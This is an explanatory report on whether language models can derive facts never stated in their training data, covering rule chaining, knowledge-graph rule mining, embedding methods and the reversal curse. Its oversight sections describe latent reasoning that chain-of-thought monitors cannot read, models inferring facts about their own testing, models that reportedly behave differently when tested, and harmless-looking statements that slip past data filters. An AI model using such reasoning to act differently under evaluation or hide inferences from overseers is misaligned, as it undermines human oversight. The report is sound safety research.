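# When language models can derive facts never stated in their training data, and why this matters for oversight

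## The question and the ideas needed to follow it

A large language model is a computer program that learns to produce text by training on a very large collection of documents, and it also learns many of the facts in them. Suppose one document contains "Ann works at Orlo" and an unrelated one contains "Orlo is based in Lund", but no document states the city where Ann works. A person who had read both sentences could name the city. A model trained on both may or may not be able to, and people who oversee such models sometimes need to know whether it can. For them, the unstated fact might be a step in making a weapon, or something about the model itself and how its developer tests it.

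### Four things that are easy to confuse

Researchers often write a fact as a triple: subject, relation, object. Ann's job becomes (Ann, works at, Orlo) and the company's location (Orlo, based in, Lund). Each of these is a premise, meaning a fact stated in training from which another fact could be derived. The target fact is the one under test, stated nowhere in training, here (Ann, works in, Lund). Four different claims about a model and a fact are then possible:

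- The model saw the fact. Some training document states it, as with both premises. Only the training data can settle this.
- The model can recall the fact. Asked where Ann works, it answers "Orlo", with nothing in the question to give the answer away.
- The fact is derivable. It follows from the premises by a stated rule, in this case that people work in the city where their employer is based. The rule matters, since Ann might work from a branch office, and anyone who rejects the rule should not call the target fact derivable. No model comes into it: the inference is available whether or not a model makes it.
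- The model derives the fact. It answers "Lund", and it does so because of the premises, not because the answer stood in some forgotten document or because Lund was a lucky guess.

Language models can fail to recall facts they saw in training. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, giving each model the original passage up to the point where the key item appears. A fact counted as encoded, meaning held somewhere inside the model, if the model could supply the item. It counted as known only if the model also answered four questions about it, two of them in the reverse direction. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95–98% of the facts, but without written reasoning they failed the stricter test on 25–33%. That test is demanding, and reversed questions account for part of the gap. Even so, a model that cannot place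 Ann in Lund may have failed to recall one of the premises, in which case its failure is not evidence about its ability to infer.

### How a model comes to hold a fact

The model is a neural network, a system of simple processing units arranged in layers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, defines a weight as the strength of a connection between two units. Training the model means adjusting its weights.

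In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model receives a stretch of text and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The training algorithm then changes the weights slightly to make the token that actually follows more probable. For example, if the text is "Ann works at Orlo", the algorithm raises the probability of "Orlo" after "Ann works at". Pretraining repeats this over billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months, and produces what developers call a base model.

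No step of this procedure rewards the model for answering "Lund" to a question about Ann. Separate adjustments, perhaps weeks apart, link Ann to Orlo and Orlo to Lund. If no document requires both links at once, any ability to combine them must arise as a by-product of training.

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. It may use the same next-token procedure as pretraining. Developers also use reinforcement learning, rewarding outputs they want and penalising those they do not. Fine-tuning is convenient for experimenters who want to teach a model invented facts, such as Ann's job, but it is an imperfect stand-in for pretraining. *The Future of Facts* (2026) reviews earlier studies and reports that models learn new facts slowly this way and generalise from them considerably worse than from facts in the prompt, for example when a question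 reverses the fact or needs a syllogism.

A model does not use its training documents after training ends. A fact is "stored in the weights" if the weights lead the model to produce it when the prompt does not contain it. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites two estimates of how much the weights can store, about 2 and about 3.6 bits of knowledge per parameter (here, per weight). By these estimates, a model with 8 billion weights can store 2 to 3.6 gigabytes, which is too little for a copy of all its training text.

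The weights also don't work like a database with one entry per fact. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) followed two open models through training and asked for the same facts in six formats, including open questions, multiple choice and true-or-false statements. If every format drew on a single entry, a model that could produce a fact in one format should also have produced it in any other format it had already mastered. It failed to do so in about half of the cases (47.9% for the smaller model, 50.3% for the larger). In a second experiment, they searched for small sets of components that mattered for one fact in one format. For facts about official languages, switching these components off cut accuracy in the chosen format by 29–89% and changed accuracy in the other formats by at most 8%.

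In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) looked for the smallest set of layers that two open models need to complete a sentence such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". They found that most facts required several layers, often with unneeded layers in between, and that a second, longer route through other layers also produced the answer.

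A single question is therefore a poor test of whether a model has learned a premise it needs for an inference. Similarly, a developer who removes a fact in one format cannot assume that it is gone in other formats.

### One forward pass, and steps the model writes down

To answer a question, a language model processes the text through its layers in a fixed order and outputs probabilities for the next token. This computation is called a forward pass. The system then picks a token, adds it to the text and runs another forward pass for the following token.

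Within a pass, results move only from earlier layers to later ones. A great deal can happen side by side, but the number of steps that can happen one after another has a ceiling, and a hard question does not raise it. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, put numbers on that ceiling for Google's open Gemma 3 models by breaking the computation into elementary operations and counting the longest chain. For the largest of them, with 27 billion weights, they arrived at an upper bound of

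11,322 + 20 × log₂ T

where T is the number of tokens in the text. Doubling the length of the text adds only 20 operations. At the maximum length the total is 11,662, against 4,490 for the smallest model in the family. These are elementary operations such as one addition or one multiplication, so they do not translate into a number of facts that a model could chain together.

The ceiling does not apply to a token the model has already written, because that token enters the next pass at the first layer. Written reasoning, also called chain of thought, relies on this. Once the model writes "Ann works at Orlo", later passes can start from Orlo as if the user had supplied it. An immediate answer is one with no written reasoning before it. It may still take several tokens, and so several passes, but the model cannot write down an intermediate result.

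Future designs could change this arrangement. In September 2026, *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) described press reports that OpenAI had built its Astra model with a new architecture that might make its reasoning harder to monitor. According to *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist replied that the depth of computation in the company's current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues also surveyed openly available models and found that depth has grown slowly in recent years. They expect slow growth to continue as ordinary models get larger, but a large jump if developers adopt designs that carry internal states from one token to the next without turning them into words.

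### Reasoning from the prompt and reasoning from memory

If a user types both sentences about Ann and Orlo into the prompt and then asks for the city, the model only has to read the prompt. Evans's talk *Out of Context Reasoning in LLMs* (2023) contrasts this with the case where the premises are in separate training documents and the prompt contains only the question. The second case is much harder for models. *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) tested three large open models with written reasoning switched off, and they combined two facts from the prompt every time but two facts from memory in only 37–64% of cases.

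Evans's later primer, *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs* (2026), gives the usual definition. Out-of-context reasoning happens when a model reaches a conclusion that takes non-trivial reasoning, and that reasoning does not appear in the context window, which contains the prompt and anything the model has written so far. The main example is the question of who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year Taylor Swift was born. A model allowed to write its steps can note that Swift was born in 1989 and then look for that year's laureate. A model told to answer immediately has to get from Swift to Camilo José Cela without "1989" appearing in the context window. Both this question and the one about Ann are two-hop questions, meaning that they need two facts in sequence.

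Definitions of out-of-context reasoning differ on borderline cases. Evans also includes long arithmetic done without intermediate steps, even though all the numbers are in the prompt. In *Out-of-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Shaki, La Malfa and colleagues instead emphasize that the model encounters the premises only in training. Ann's case meets both conditions, and this report uses the term in that narrower sense, where neither the premises nor the steps appear in the prompt or the output.

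In the talk, Evans says the model may retrieve each premise during the forward pass and combine them there, or training may already have combined them, so that the model can recall "Ann works in Lund" like any other fact. Both may happen together. Evans thought a model was very unlikely to connect a hundred premises in the forward pass, but left open the possibility that training could connect them. To look for such inferences, Evans suggests training one model on the premises and the conclusion and another on the premises alone, then checking whether the two behave alike and represent the conclusion alike internally.

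A correct answer does not by itself show that a model reasoned its way there, because it may have memorised the answer. The primer says of this distinction, "Often we do not know for sure." Evans considers the Swift answer "probably not memorized", which is reasonable, but a page listing events of 1989 could well mention both the singer's birth and the prize. Researchers usually address this problem by using invented facts. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, fine-tuned models on such facts so that a success could not come from earlier exposure. But this brings back the problem with fine-tuning, because a model may fail to combine two facts it learned in fine-tuning and still combine two that it met thousands of times in pretraining.

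### Why an overseer should care

Developers filter dangerous material out of training data, and may try to delete it from a model afterwards. Both measures are less effective if the model can infer the missing facts from the ordinary science that remains.

A model may also work out facts about its own training and testing. Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, linked out-of-context reasoning to situational awareness, which includes a model's ability to recognise whether it is being tested. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* says some models can already tell tests from real use and change their behaviour to match. They may do this using clues in the prompt, without having inferred anything from training.

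The remaining worry is about monitoring. People or other models can read a model's written reasoning and stop it if necessary, but they have no reasoning to read when the model makes an inference without writing out the steps.

How much this matters for oversight depends on how good models are at out-of-context reasoning. Evans argued in 2023 that if they are poor at it, filtering training data could be very effective, and models would have to reach new conclusions through text that someone can check. Early results suggested that models were poor at it, but those results are now out of date. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, found that newer models answer a fair share of 2-hop and 3-hop questions without writing out their reasoning, which older models rarely did.

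The first step in judging what a particular model can derive is therefore to list what follows from the facts in its training data, and by which rules. Published results then suggest which of those inferences the model is likely to make, because some kinds are much harder for it than others. A controlled test can measure whether it makes them, using premises the model has been shown to know and a target fact it cannot have seen. The same method can be applied to information that a developer has withheld or deleted, and to what a model could work out about itself.

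## Listing what follows from a set of facts

Researchers call a set of triples a knowledge graph. Its points, called entities, are people, companies and places, and each relation is a labelled link from one entity to another. Real knowledge graphs have many gaps, and two lines of research deal with filling them. Link prediction uses the links a graph already has to predict missing ones. Rule induction searches example facts for general rules, such as "a parent's parent is a grandparent". Both help in listing what a body of training facts implies.

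### Six kinds of rule

Many useful rules fit one of six patterns. In the table, r(x, y) means that x has relation r to y, ∧ means "and", ⇒ means "implies" and ¬ means "not". Each rule holds for any entities x, y and z.

| Pattern | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetry | r(x, y) ⇒ r(y, x) | If Ann is married to Ben, Ben is married to Ann. |
| Antisymmetry | r(x, y) ⇒ ¬r(y, x) | If Ann is a parent of Cleo, Cleo is not a parent of Ann. |
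| Inversion | r₁(x, y) ⇒ r₂(y, x) | If Eva manages Ann, Ann reports to Eva. |
| Implication | r₁(x, y) ⇒ r₂(x, y) | If Ann is the mother of Cleo, Ann is a parent of Cleo. |
| Composition | r₁(x, y) ∧ r₂(y, z) ⇒ r₃(x, z) | If Ann works at Orlo and Orlo is based in Lund, Ann works in Lund. |
| Transitivity | r(x, y) ∧ r(y, z) ⇒ r(x, z) | If Lund is located in Skåne and Skåne in Sweden, Lund is located in Sweden. |

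*RotatE* (Sun, Deng et al., 2019) defines symmetry, antisymmetry, inversion and composition in this way. *Rot-Pro* (Song, Luo and Huang, 2021) adds transitivity, which is the composition of a relation with itself.

Unlike the other rules, antisymmetry (mathematicians would say asymmetry) has a negative conclusion, which a triple cannot express. It therefore adds no facts to the list, but it rules some out, which helps in spotting errors.

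Transitivity can make the list long. As Song and colleagues note, a chain of m entities under a transitive relation has m(m − 1)/2 true links in all. For ten places, each inside the next, 9 stated links are enough to derive the other 36.

### Applying the rules until nothing new appears

Suppose that a model's training documents state eight facts:

- (Ann, works at, Orlo)
- (Orlo, based in, Lund)
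- (Lund, located in, Skåne)
- (Skåne, located in, Sweden)
- (Ann, married to, Ben)
- (Ann, mother of, Cleo)
- (Cleo, mother of, Dan)
- (Eva, manages, Ann)

Four of the rules come directly from the table: "married to" is symmetric, "reports to" is the inverse of "manages", "mother of" implies "parent of", and "located in" is transitive. Three more are compositions. Someone who works at a company works in the city where it is based, someone who works in a place also works in any larger place that contains it, and a parent's parent is a grandparent. We assume for now that none of the seven rules has exceptions.

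Forward chaining means applying every rule to all the facts available, adding the conclusions to the facts, and repeating until a round adds nothing. The first round uses only the stated facts and produces six new ones:

- (Ben, married to, Ann), from the marriage of Ann and Ben
- (Ann, reports to, Eva), from Eva managing Ann
- (Ann, parent of, Cleo), from Ann being Cleo's mother
- (Cleo, parent of, Dan), from Cleo being Dan's mother
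- (Ann, works in, Lund), from Ann's job and Orlo's location
- (Lund, located in, Sweden), from Lund being in Skåne and Skåne in Sweden

The second round can use these as well, and produces three more:

- (Ann, grandparent of, Dan), from the two "parent of" facts
- (Ann, works in, Skåne), from Ann working in Lund and Lund being in Skåne
- (Ann, works in, Sweden), from Ann working in Lund and Lund being in Sweden

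The third round only finds facts that are already in the set. For example, Ann works in Skåne and Skåne is in Sweden, which again gives the fact that Ann works in Sweden. The procedure stops here, with nine facts derived from eight premises. It always has to stop, because the rules never introduce a new entity or relation, and nine entities and ten relations allow only 810 triples.

The stated premises behind each new fact are worth recording, as is the number of steps (rule applications) needed to derive it. Deriving that Ann works in Lund takes two premises and one step. Deriving that Ann is Dan's grandparent also takes two premises but three steps: two to turn "mother of" into "parent of" and one to combine the results.

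The number of rounds can be smaller than the number of steps. The two "parent of" steps don't depend on each other, so the grandparent fact needs only two rounds. Because a forward pass can perform only a limited number of sequential steps, the number of rounds may be the better guide to how difficult an immediate answer is. Neither count describes what a model does. For instance, a model may have learned a shortcut from "mother's mother" to "grandparent" and so skip the "parent of" facts.

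### Why a missing fact is not a false one

Most of these rules hold because of what the words mean, but the rule about Ann's place of work has an exception, which is branch offices. *Neurosymbolic Methods for Rule Mining* (Ławrynowicz, Galárraga and colleagues, 2024) calls rules with exceptions soft rules. One of its examples is that people speak the official language of the country where they were born, which may not be true of someone who grew up elsewhere.

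A soft rule gives only a probable conclusion, so the list needs an estimate of how probable it is. We can estimate this by counting how often the rule is right in a large set of known facts, but the cases where it is wrong are hard to count because knowledge graphs contain almost no negative facts. If a graph has no triple for Ann living in Lund, she may live somewhere else, or nobody may have recorded where she lives.

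The closed-world assumption is that every absent fact is false, and it can be badly wrong. Galárraga, Razniewski and colleagues (2016) report in *Predicting Completeness in Knowledge Bases* that Wikidata, a large public knowledge graph, listed a father for only 2% of the people in it at the time. Under the closed-world assumption, the other 98% had no father. Under the open-world assumption, an absent fact is unknown. This is also the right assumption for a language model's training text, which leaves out many true facts.

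### Scoring a rule

Under the open-world assumption, a graph provides no counterexamples to a rule, even if the rule is wrong. *AMIE* (Galárraga, Teflioudi and colleagues, 2013) proposed a compromise called the partial completeness assumption (PCA). If a graph contains at least one home for Ann, the PCA treats her list of homes as complete, so any other place counts as false. If the graph contains no home for Ann, every place counts as unknown.

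The difference shows up in a small made-up example. Take the rule

works at(x, y) ∧ based in(y, z) ⇒ lives in(x, z)

and a graph that gives an employer, and that employer's city, for ten people. Each has one employer, and each employer has one city. According to the graph, four of the ten live in their employer's city and two live only in some other city. The graph lists no home for the remaining four.

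- Support is the number of the rule's conclusions that are in the graph. Here it is 4.
- Standard confidence is support divided by all the conclusions the rule produces: 4/10, or 40%. It counts the four people with no listed home as failures.
- PCA confidence is support divided by the conclusions about people who have at least one listed home: 4/(4 + 2), or 67%.

In general, for a rule with conditions B and conclusion r(x, y), the two confidence measures are

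standard confidence = support / number of pairs (x, y) that satisfy B

PCA confidence = support / number of pairs (x, y) that satisfy B and where r(x, y′) is in the graph for some y′

The assumption behind the second measure is safe for relations that allow only one answer, such as place of birth, but less safe where several answers are normal. Ławrynowicz and colleagues give the example of a graph that lists French as a language of Emmanuel Macron, the French president. Under the PCA, the claim that Macron speaks English would then count as false.

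Galárraga, Teflioudi and colleagues built these measures into AMIE, a program that finds rules by itself. It starts from a conclusion such as "x lives in y" and adds conditions one at a time. It drops any rule that accounts for less than 1% of the known facts matching its conclusion, because more conditions can only lower that share. AMIE does inductive logic programming, which means learning logical rules from examples. Earlier systems of this kind were slow and usually needed explicit counterexamples. On YAGO2, a knowledge graph of about 948,000 facts drawn from Wikipedia, AMIE finished in under four minutes, while an older system, ALEPH, had to be stopped after a day on some relations.

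To find out how well the scores predict a rule's accuracy, the researchers looked at conclusions that were not in YAGO2. They checked them against a newer version of the graph and, where that did not settle the matter, checked samples of 30 by hand against Wikipedia. The Max Planck Institute for Informatics published the results rule by rule, and five of them show how far the scores can be off:

| Rule | Standard confidence | PCA confidence | New conclusions found correct |
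|---|---|---|---|
| If B is married to A, A is married to B | 53% | 92% | 100% |
| If A's spouse lives in B, A lives in B | 34% | 70% | 75% |
| If A lives in a place located in B, A lives in B | 18% | 18% | 90% |
| If A influenced a citizen of B, A is a citizen of B | 11% | 52% | 3% |
| If A died in B, A was born in B | 9% | 23% | 0% |

The marriage rule is true by definition, but its standard confidence is only 53% because YAGO2 often stores a marriage in one direction only. The PCA corrects most of that. It makes no difference to the rule about larger places, whose conditions already require A to have a listed home, so the two measures are always equal. Both are low, probably because the graph tends to list a person's city but not the country. The rule about influence does fairly well for people whose citizenship is in the graph and very badly for the rest, who may differ in other ways,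 such as having lived in earlier centuries.

Together, the ten rules with the highest PCA confidence produced 135,000 new conclusions, of which 39% were correct. An overseer should therefore check the conclusions a mined rule produces, and should not read the rule's confidence as the probability that any one of them is true.

A rule may also score highly on the basis of very few examples. In a smaller sample of YAGO2, AMIE found almost exactly the rule in the worked example, that people live where their employer is located. The Max Planck Institute for Informatics lists the rule with a standard confidence of 40% and a PCA confidence of 100%. But AMIE was set to accept any rule with a support of at least 2, so the 40% could mean two people out of five.

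Even a reliable rule may rarely apply. In *Post-Pruning vs. Early Stopping*, Eiter, Soldà and Xia (2026) kept the 1% of rules with the highest PCA confidence from a large set mined from relations between English words. Those rules could reach the right answer to only 6.2% of the test questions. The 1% with the highest support could reach it for 71.9%, although they ranked it less accurately. A rule's support is therefore worth recording alongside its confidence.

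### Chaining uncertain rules

AMIE does not feed its conclusions back into the graph, so it never bases one guess on another. Forward chaining does feed them back, so the uncertainty can grow. Suppose that, based on her employer, there is a 67% chance that Ann lives in Lund, and that about 70% of married couples share a home. The chance that Ann and Ben share a home in Lund is then 0.67 × 0.70, or about 47%. This calculation assumes that couples are equally likely to share a home whether or not one of them lives near work. It also leaves out the chance that Ben lives in Lund but not with Ann.

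However, a conclusion that takes more steps to derive can be at least as certain as one that takes fewer. If Ann works at an Orlo branch in Malmö, another city in Skåne, then "Ann works in Lund" is false, but "Ann works in Skåne" and "Ann works in Sweden" are still true. These two conclusions take more steps to derive than "Ann works in Lund" but are at least as probable. The list therefore needs separate columns for the number of steps and the degree of certainty.

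### How the form of storage limits inference

So far the facts have been sentences on a list, and any rule could be applied to any of them. A neural network stores facts as numbers, and how it does so can make one pattern easy to capture and another impossible. *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts* (Hinton, 1986) gave an early demonstration that such a network can fill in missing facts. The network learned 100 of the 104 relationships in two family trees of the same shape, one English and one Italian, and then had to complete the other four. It got all four right in one training run and three in another. Some of its internal units had come to represent a person's generation or branch of the family, which no training example mentioned. Four test cases are very few, but learning a set of numbers for each entity became a standard approach to link prediction.

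TransE, a link prediction method from 2013, is simple enough to show the limits with a little algebra. It gives each entity a vector, which is a list of numbers marking a point in space, and gives each relation a vector that works as a shift. For a true triple (h, r, t), the method tries to make

h + r ≈ t

so that starting at Ann and making the "works at" shift leads to Orlo. To answer a question, it ranks all entities by their distance from h + r.

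Now take a symmetric relation such as "married to". Both directions must hold:

Ann + r = Ben and Ben + r = Ann

Substituting the first equation into the second gives Ann + 2r = Ann, so r = 0 and Ann = Ben. TransE can fit a marriage exactly only by putting both spouses at the same point, which makes them identical in every other respect the model represents. Every other symmetric relation would also have a shift of zero, so "married to" and "neighbour of" would be the same relation.

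Sun and colleagues designed RotatE to avoid this. It uses complex numbers, which can be pictured as points on a plane, and a relation turns each of an entity's points around the origin by a fixed angle. In each coordinate,

t = h × e^(iθ)

where θ is the angle for that relation. A symmetric relation has to return to its starting point after two turns, so 2θ must be a multiple of 360°. That allows θ = 180° as well as θ = 0°, and with a half-turn in at least some coordinates Ann and Ben stay apart. Different symmetric relations can use half-turns in different coordinates. Inversion is just as easy, because the inverse relation turns by the same angle the other way.

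Composition works because turning twice adds the angles:

e^(iθ₁) × e^(iθ₂) = e^(i(θ₁ + θ₂))

If "works at" is a turn of 40° in one coordinate and "based in" is a turn of 70°, going from Ann to Orlo to Lund is a turn of 110°. When the training data include both the employer and the city of work for enough other people, the method will learn a turn of about 110° for "works in", and Lund will rank high as the city where Ann works, although no triple links the two. TransE handles composition similarly, by adding shifts. Both methods give the same result whichever relation comes first, so they represent a mother's husband and a husband's mother identically.

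Sun and colleagues looked at the angles that RotatE had learned from a graph of word relations without being given rules about symmetry or inverses. For "similar to", which is symmetric, the angles were all close to 0° or 180°. For the inverse relations "hypernym" (a more general term) and "hyponym" (a more specific one), the two angles added up to 0° or 360°.

Song and colleagues point out that RotatE cannot properly represent transitive relations. If "located in" is transitive, making its turn twice must have the same effect as making it once. So 2θ must equal θ, up to full turns, which is only possible if θ = 0°. Lund, Skåne and Sweden would then all be at the same point. Song and colleagues' own method, Rot-Pro, adds a projection, an operation like casting a shadow onto a line. Projecting twice has the same effect as projecting once, which is the property that transitivity needs. The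 three places can then have the same projection while staying at different points. But if their projections are identical, the method cannot tell which place contains which, and "Sweden is located in Lund" fits as well as "Lund is located in Sweden".

These proofs concern exact fits, but in practice link prediction only has to rank the right answer above the wrong ones. On the hardest part of a benchmark about countries and regions, which involves nested places, RotatE scored 0.95 out of 1 and Rot-Pro scored 0.998. TransE also did fairly well on FB15k, a popular benchmark that includes symmetric relations, although about 81% of the benchmark's test facts follow from a single triple linking the same two entities.

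These particular limits do not carry over to a language model, even one trained on text from a knowledge graph, because it is not restricted to one shift or turn per relation. Since it may well have other limits, success on one pattern is weak evidence of success on the next, and each entry in the list should name the rule used to derive it.

### The finished list

The table below contains the nine facts from forward chaining and three that depend on further soft rules. Each pair of names under "Premises" stands for the stated fact that links them. "Certain" means certain if the premises are true. The percentages are the illustrative ones used above.

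| Target fact | Rule | Premises | Steps | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben is married to Ann | Symmetry | Ann–Ben | 1 | Certain |
| Ann reports to Eva | Inversion | Eva–Ann | 1 | Certain |
| Ann is a parent of Cleo | Implication | Ann–Cleo | 1 | Certain |
| Cleo is a parent of Dan | Implication | Cleo–Dan | 1 | Certain |
| Ann is a grandparent of Dan | Implication, composition | Ann–Cleo, Cleo–Dan | 3 | Certain |
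| Lund is located in Sweden | Transitivity | Lund–Skåne, Skåne–Sweden | 1 | Certain |
| Ann works in Lund | Composition | Ann–Orlo, Orlo–Lund | 1 | Probable |
| Ann works in Skåne | Composition | Ann–Orlo, Orlo–Lund, Lund–Skåne | 2 | At least as probable as Lund |
| Ann works in Sweden | Composition, transitivity | Ann–Orlo, Orlo–Lund, Lund–Skåne, Skåne–Sweden | 3 | At least as probable as Skåne |
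| Ben is the father of Cleo | Composition: a mother's husband is the father | Ann–Ben, Ann–Cleo | 1 | Probable |
| Ann lives in Lund | Composition: people live where their employer is based | Ann–Orlo, Orlo–Lund | 1 | About 67% |
| Ben lives in Lund | Composition: the rule about employers, then spouses share a home | Ann–Orlo, Orlo–Lund, Ann–Ben | 2 | About 47% |

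## Inferences from a single stored fact: reversal, symmetry and implication

Models trained in the usual way often fail to draw inferences from memory by symmetry, inversion or implication, even though these seem the easiest because they need only one premise. Models that do draw them often apply the same rule where it does not hold.

### An early test of six rules

Kassner, Krojer and Schütze (2020), in *Are Pretrained Language Models Symbolic Reasoners Over Knowledge?*, treated a language model like a link prediction method. They trained BERT, a small model design from Google, from scratch using only invented triples. During training, BERT predicts randomly hidden words from the words on both sides.

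Each of six rules had its own set of triples, with up to 500 relations per set. Half of the relations obeyed the rule, and the other half produced random facts. The training data contained all the premises and 90% of the conclusions, so the model could learn the rule from examples. It then had to fill in the object of each remaining conclusion. In the table below, equivalence means that two relations have the same meaning.

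| Rule | Example | Precision on unseen conclusions |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | A bird can fly, so a bird is able to fly. | 98.28% |
| Symmetry | Ann is married to Ben, so Ben is married to Ann. | 98.40% |
| Inversion | Eva manages Ann, so Ann reports to Eva. | 87.21% |
| Implication | A dog is a mammal, so a dog has hair. | 80.53% |
| Negation | Jupiter is big, so Jupiter is not small. | 20.54% |
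| Composition | Leopards are faster than sheep and sheep are faster than snails, so leopards are faster than snails. | 0.01% |

The model reproduced at least 99.95% of the training facts in every case, so forgetting the premises does not explain the differences. It seemed to have learned four of the five rules that need one premise.

Kassner and colleagues then tested random relations, where a fact doesn't imply its reverse. The model still reversed close to 100% of the facts. It had learned that order never matters, rather than learning which relations are symmetric. Since the training data contained no evidence against symmetry, they added relations in which the same entities appeared on both sides but no fact held in both directions. The model still recognised as one-way only 14.85% of the test facts with these relations. When they added similar evidence to the training data for inversion,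 the model's score fell from 87% to 17%.

The low scores also depended on the data. The negation score rose to 91% when the vocabulary shrank from 1,000 attributes to 125, although the model had learned pairs of opposites rather than the meaning of "not". The composition score reached 76% when entities came in groups of ten that behaved alike.

These figures are dated, because the BERT model was tiny by today's standards and was trained only on artificial data, and later models are much better at composition. But the symmetry result still shows why tests should include invalid conclusions, since this model would have scored 98% on a test made up only of valid ones.

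### The reversal curse

Most current language models predict each token from the tokens before it, and they typically make the opposite error to BERT's, failing to reverse a fact even when the reversal is valid. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) named this failure in *The Reversal Curse*. They used GPT-4 to invent people with unique descriptions, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time". The training data contained 30 paraphrases of each fact, which always put the name first for 30 of these people and the description first for another 30. A further group appeared in both orders, to show the model that such sentences can be reversed.

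After fine-tuning on this data, the largest GPT-3 model gave these results:

| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |

The 50% is lower partly because a whole description is harder to match exactly than a name. In the reverse direction, when given a description, the model assigned the right name no higher a probability than a random name from the training set. Larger models, other training settings and about 13 times as much data did not help. However, models could easily reverse the original sentence when it was in the prompt.

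Next-token training may explain this. A sentence that starts with Daphne Barrington's name trains the model to predict the film title from the name. It also trains the model to predict the name, but only from the text before the sentence, which does not include the description. Berglund and colleagues suggest that an update may store information about the film with the name, but that nothing causes it to store information about the name with the film.

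Facts about real people show a similar asymmetry. When GPT-4 was asked for the parents of 1,000 celebrities, it succeeded 79% of the time, which produced 1,573 pairs of parent and child. When given the parent from each pair, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. This is weaker evidence than the experiment with invented people, because the 33% may be the pairs that some document states in both directions. OpenAI may also have trained GPT-4 not to discuss private individuals, although Llama models without such training showed the same pattern.

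In *Can Language Models Act as Knowledge Bases at Scale?*, He, Wang and Wang (2024) trained T5 and Llama 2 models on 46 million Wikidata triples, always asking them to predict the object. These models had more trouble inferring missing inverse facts than missing compositions. BERT had more trouble with compositions, so the order of difficulty depends on the kind of model.

Newer models still have trouble with reversal, at least when they answer immediately. Calderon and colleagues tested models including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro (both since superseded) and found that they did worse on reverse questions, but not when they were given four answers to choose from. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have stored the fact but fail to retrieve it. The options may instead let a model work forwards. If the question is which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, and Oasis is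 one of the options, the model only has to recall where Oasis first played.

Written reasoning may help in the same way, because a model can list candidates and check each one. It recovered 40–65% of the facts models had encoded but could not recall directly, and helped most with rare facts and reverse questions. The reversal curse therefore does little to protect a sensitive fact if users can let the model reason in writing.

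### What makes reversal work

Developers can add a training signal for the reverse direction if next-token training gives none. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained on every text twice, once as written and once backwards, while keeping names and other chosen phrases intact (*Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, 2024). Developers can also change the training objective. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, which is trained to fill in blanks, scored about 80% on a reversal task where Llama scored 0%.

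Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, showed that the training objective affects whether models can reverse a fact. They taught models many facts in both directions and others only forwards, then asked about the forward-only facts in reverse. Models trained on ordinary next-token prediction scored near zero. Models did better when trained to fill in blanks, as BERT is, or to predict the next token in text where a copy of the sentence with some words hidden comes before the complete sentence.

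| Test facts | Filling in blanks | Next-token training with a masked copy | Either method, source entity never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple artificial facts | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Comparisons of nonsense words | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Invented celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

The source entity comes first in the forward sentence and is the answer to the reverse question. When training never hid it, the model never had to predict it from the rest of the sentence, and every score fell to zero. This probably also explains why BERT reversed facts so readily in 2020, since its training hid subjects as well as objects.

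A model trained to predict the name from the description is closer to recalling the reverse fact than to inferring it. Evidence from inside the model is consistent with this. Coda-Forno and colleagues found that the model's representation of a fact was far from that of its reverse, and they found no sign of a common "reverse this" operation linking the two. They conclude that the model probably stores the two directions separately, although their method could only detect linear operations. If so, deleting a fact in one direction may leave the other intact.

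Next-token models can learn to reverse facts under special conditions. In *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, Wang and Sun (2025) gave every entity a unique symbol instead of an ordinary name. After training on many other facts in both directions, standard models usually ranked the correct reverse answer first or close to it. Wang and Sun suspect that ordinary names cause two problems. The model may represent a person differently when the name is in its input than when it is about to output the name, and learning about one person may disturb what it has stored about people with similar names.

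Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, got partial reversal with ordinary names by adding statements that seem to say nothing. They paired real first names at random into 100 married couples and fine-tuned a Llama model with 1 billion weights. For Alice and Bob, the training data stated that:

- the name of Alice's husband is Bob
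- the wife of Alice's husband is Alice
- the name of Bob is Bob

When asked for Bob's wife, the model was right about half the time, compared with almost never after training on the forward fact alone. Accuracy was nearly 100% when the "names" were one-token numbers but only 10% for names of three tokens. When "the name of Alice is Alice" replaced the second statement, the model never learned to reverse the fact. In many of its errors, the model took a shortcut and copied the name from the question, giving Bob as Bob's own wife.

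Such statements are a concern for oversight because they look harmless, and a filter designed to remove the fact that Bob's wife is Alice could easily miss them.

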